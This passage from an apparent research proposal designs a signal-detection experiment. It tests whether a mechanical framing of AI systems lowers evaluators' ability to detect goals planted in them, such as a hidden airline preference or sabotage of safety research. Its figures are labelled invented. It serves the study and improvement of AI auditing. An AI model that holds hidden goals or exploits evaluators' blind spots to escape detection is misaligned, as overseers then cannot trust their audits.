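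For the last question, participants would predict what the assistant will do if Halden Air stops flying to the user's destination. It might suggest a nearby airport that Halden still serves, offer the cheapest remaining flight, or keep recommending a flight that no longer exists. The researchers would know what each system usually does because they would have run it in the changed situation beforehand.

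Asking evaluators to predict the assistant's behavior helps identify those who only dislike the word "goal." Someone might answer "no" for the goal-trained assistant and still predict that it will send users to the other airport. This person understands the behavior but objects to the word. An evaluator who answers "no" and expects the assistant to choose the cheapest flight has missed behavior that affects users.

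Evaluators should also rate how far the systems can plan, work toward goals and feel, and each rating should be reported separately. Half of the evaluators should give these ratings before they see any conversations, to measure the effect of the description alone. The other half should give them at the end, so that the ratings can't influence their verdicts.

### Calculating sensitivity and threshold

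Signal detection theory can separate sensitivity from the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give a standard account in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, systems make impressions of varying strength on the evaluator, who says "yes" whenever an impression is stronger than some threshold. Systems with the goal make stronger impressions on average, but their range of strengths overlaps with that of systems without it.

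The hit rate is the share of goal-trained systems that get a "yes," and the false-alarm rate is the share of controls that do. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of sensitivity (d', pronounced "d-prime") and threshold (c):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

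The measure d' is the distance between the evaluator's average impressions of the two kinds of system. When d' is 0, the evaluator can't tell the two kinds apart. The measure c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the evaluator leans toward "no," and a negative c means the evaluator leans toward "yes."

Suppose evaluators with the neutral description say "yes" to 80 percent of the goal-trained systems and 30 percent of the controls. Then z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d' is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and c is −(0.842 − 0.524)/2 = −0.16. The table shows these results and two ways machine framing might change them. All the rates are invented.

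| Invented case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Machine framing that only raises the threshold | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 | 74% |
| Machine framing that blinds | 65% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.07 | 67.5% |

As with the hospital carts, the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two machine cases, because it falls from 80 to 65 percent in both. If evaluators have raised their threshold, false alarms also fall and d' stays almost the same. Evaluators who have become worse at detecting goals miss more of them without raising fewer false alarms, so their d' falls.

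We can also convert d' into how often an evaluator who is shown two systems side by side, one with the goal and one without, would correctly pick the one with the goal. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, the neutral group and the group with the higher threshold would both be right about 83 percent of the time, and the blinded group about 74 percent.

A change in c does not by itself show that evaluators have become more cautious. In the blinding case, c rises from −0.16 to 0.07 even though evaluators say "yes" to exactly as many controls as before. It rises because the systems with the goal now make a weaker impression on evaluators, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured.

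The formulas assume that impressions follow a normal curve and vary equally for both kinds of system. The second assumption could easily fail if some planted goals are blatant and others subtle, while the controls are all much alike. Suppose impressions of the goal-trained systems vary one and a half times as much as impressions of the controls. If the neutral group then raised its threshold until false alarms fell from 30 to 17 percent, hits would fall only to 71 percent, and d' would appear to rise from 1.37 to 1.51. This apparent increase could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

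Researchers can test this assumption with the confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts alone. They can calculate the two rates several times, first counting only confident "yes" answers, then all "yes" answers, then adding hesitant "no" answers, and see whether d' stays the same.

### When caution does harm

Whether a higher threshold is a mistake depends on how common the goal is and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 systems, 100 of which have the goal, and the same invented rates apply.

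| Invented case | Misses among 100 systems with the goal | False alarms among 900 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 20 | 270 |
| Higher threshold | 35 | 153 |
| Blinding | 35 | 270 |

The higher threshold adds 15 misses and removes 117 false alarms, so it does harm only if a miss is more than 7.8 times as bad as a false alarm (117 / 15 = 7.8). For example, if a false alarm means a week of unnecessary investigation, an institute would prefer the neutral group's verdicts only if it thought catching one more hidden goal was worth about eight weeks of work or more. Blinding does harm however minor a miss is, because it removes no false alarms.

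The break-even point is much higher when goals are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems had the goal, the higher threshold would add 1.5 misses on average and remove about 129 false alarms, so it would do more harm than good only if a miss were more than about 86 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a plan to sabotage safety research could well be that bad, but missing a bias toward a particular airline probably wouldn't be.

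A formula for the best threshold appears in *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, which applied it to monkeys' decisions. In terms of hidden goals, it is:

best c = ln[(systems without the goal / systems with it) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

If 900 systems lack the goal and 100 have it, the best c is 0 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. When a miss is 50 times as bad, the best c for the neutral group is about −1.3. Even the neutral group would then require far too much evidence, and machine framing would move the threshold further from the best value.

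The experiment can set a correct threshold. If half of the systems have the goal and evaluators lose the same small payment for either error, the best c is 0. With the invented rates, the neutral group would say "yes" slightly too readily, and the group with the higher threshold slightly too reluctantly. Caution would then be a measurable error, reducing the number of correct verdicts by about one in a hundred.

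### How many evaluators

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if it exists, using a test that would find a nonexistent difference 5 percent of the time. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 65 percent, the number of verdicts on goal-trained systems that they need from each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.80 − 0.65)²

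Here 0.725 is the average of the two hit rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. The result is about 138 verdicts per framing.

However, this would only show that hits had fallen, which happens in both machine cases. Detecting the drop in false alarms from 30 to 17 percent takes about 166 verdicts on controls per framing. Detecting the fall in d' from 1.37 to 0.91 takes about 270 verdicts each on goal-trained systems and controls, because d' combines the uncertainty of two rates. An experiment just large enough to detect the extra misses would therefore probably be too small to show which case produced them.

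These numbers also assume that every verdict is independent, as if each came from a different person. Verdicts from one evaluator tend to resemble one another, since someone who is suspicious of one system is usually suspicious of the next. A standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per evaluator and ρ is how strongly verdicts from the same person correlate. With ten verdicts each on goal-trained systems, the 138 verdicts become:

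| Correlation within an evaluator (ρ) | Verdicts needed per framing | Evaluators needed per framing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 262 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 511 | 52 |

Asking each evaluator for more verdicts reduces the number of evaluators needed, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.3, researchers would still need at least 42 per framing even if each one judged thousands of systems.

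Verdicts about one system are also related, because an obvious goal is obvious to everybody. Chen and colleagues allowed for both problems when they analyzed how often people agreed with Theta, by including differences between participants and between question topics in their statistical model. A similar model for this experiment would be:

z(probability of "yes") = b₀ + b₁G + b₂M + b₃GM + evaluator + system

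G is ½ for a system with the goal and −½ for a control, and M is 1 for the machine description and 0 for the neutral one. The last two terms account for some evaluators being more suspicious than others and some systems being more obvious. The neutral group's d' is b₁, the change in d' under machine framing is b₃, and the change in c is −b₂. In the invented cases, b₃ is −0.03 if machine framing only raises the threshold for reporting a goal, and −0.46 if it makes evaluators less able to tell systems with the goal from controls.

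The model also avoids a problem with calculating d' for each person. Someone who catches all ten goals has a hit rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. Szymanek and colleagues used a common correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe. It adds 0.5 to the hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of systems of each kind, so ten out of ten counts as 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 percent.

### Specialists and lay people

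The argument is about people who evaluate AI systems professionally, so the experiment should include them as well as lay people, who are easy to recruit online. Researchers should randomly assign the descriptions within each group, so that they don't have to compare specialists who read one version with lay people who read another. The comparison of roboticists with psychotherapists was hard to interpret because the two groups differed in much more than their knowledge of robots.

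Specialists are scarce. With a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need 81 of them across all three descriptions to detect the fall in hits, and probably more to detect a loss of sensitivity. Leaving out the agent description for specialists would reduce the number by a third and keep the most important comparison.

Language models could form a separate group, since companies already use them as auditors. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used d' and c to measure how people and GPT-4 judged whether a human or an AI had written a response, and found that GPT-4 was less sensitive than people. Automated auditors can supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but how they respond to a machine description would not be evidence of how people respond.

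### Ways to get a misleading result

The description might not change how evaluators think about the system, in which case we couldn't learn anything about machine framing from equal verdicts. This is most likely with specialists, who already know that language models predict words. The framing would be stronger if evaluators had to explain the first conversation in writing, describing either how the system produced its replies or what it was trying to do, depending on their group. After the last verdict, all evaluators could describe one system in their own words, and a coder who didn't know their group could count the mechanical and mental terms. If the groups' descriptions don't differ, the manipulation has failed.

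The experiment could also suffer from a floor effect, like the one that limited the video study, if its goals are as hard to detect as the behaviors that Kane and colleagues hid from ordinary tests. If the neutral group's d' is already 0, machine framing can't lower it. Goals that everyone finds would be just as uninformative. Some goals are much easier to find than others. On AuditBench, the automated auditor with ordinary chat identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. A pilot study should select conversations that give the neutral group a hit rate near 80 percent and a false-alarm rate near 30 percent, so that both rates have room to rise or fall.

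The experiment should also include some harder conversations. Szymanek and colleagues found that expectations shifted the threshold most when the dots were hardest to read, and machine framing may likewise matter most when the evidence is ambiguous.

Evaluators might also guess the purpose of the experiment and change their answers because of it. In the experiment with the moving dots, false percentages had almost no effect on the 26 people who worked out the purpose before the halfway point, but a large effect on everyone else. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people who recognize a manipulation may resist it, which would make machine framing look harmless. Others may give the answers they think the researchers want, and the effect would then look larger than it is.

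Each evaluator should therefore see only one description, in a study introduced as a test of how well people judge AI systems. Paying evaluators for correct verdicts gives them a reason to answer honestly. At the end, the researchers should ask them what they thought the study was about and when they began to think so. It is safer to report the results both with and without the people who guessed the purpose. One description may make the purpose easier to guess than another, so dropping everyone who guessed could leave groups that are no longer comparable.

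### What the results would say about steps 2 to 5

The experiment can't test step 1, which concerns people. It can test the other four, provided that the descriptions really changed how evaluators thought.

| Step | Supported if | Refuted, for these systems and evaluators, if |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Machine framing lowers perceived agency | The machine group rates planning lower than the neutral group does | The ratings are the same, or only the agent description changes them |
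| 3. The reduction extends to goals | Ratings for working toward goals fall too | Only ratings for feeling fall |
| 4. Observers would otherwise see goals | The neutral group says "yes" to far more goal-trained systems than controls | The neutral group rarely says "yes," even when the evidence is clear |
| 5. Lower ratings become missed goals | Ratings and hits both fall, and predictions get worse | Ratings fall, but hits and predictions do not |

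A nonsignificant result alone would not refute the hypothesis that the framing blinds people to goals. Before starting, the researchers should state the smallest effect they would care about, such as a loss of 0.46 in d', and then check whether the data rule it out. With 270 independent verdicts of each kind per framing, an observed loss of 0.03 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from a gain of about 0.30 to a loss of about 0.36. That would rule out blinding as severe as in the invented case, but not a milder form.

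If hits fell but d' stayed the same, step 5 would be true only in a weak sense. A fall in d' would support the stronger claim that machine framing makes evaluators worse judges. That evidence would be stronger if the evaluators who gave the lowest early ratings later missed the most goals, although people who are bad at the task for other reasons might show the same pattern. Machine framing could also raise d'. Viewers of the machine video were slightly better at rejecting Theta's contradictions, and evaluators who think about mechanism may be less swayed by a travel assistant's friendliness.

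Results for specialists should count for more than results for lay people where the two differ. If only lay people lost sensitivity, the argument would apply to the public's judgments of AI but not to professional evaluations.

The remedy would depend on whether the evaluators' threshold or their sensitivity had changed. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold has risen. The remedies developed for that problem would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead. Stanislaw and Todorov also report that radiologists once disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to examine every image with a low threshold first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. If machine framing had only made an institute's evaluators cautious,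 the institute could ask them to read transcripts in the same way. If the framing had made them less able to detect goals, a lower threshold would recover some of the missed goals only by adding false alarms, and the institute would do better to change how it describes the systems.
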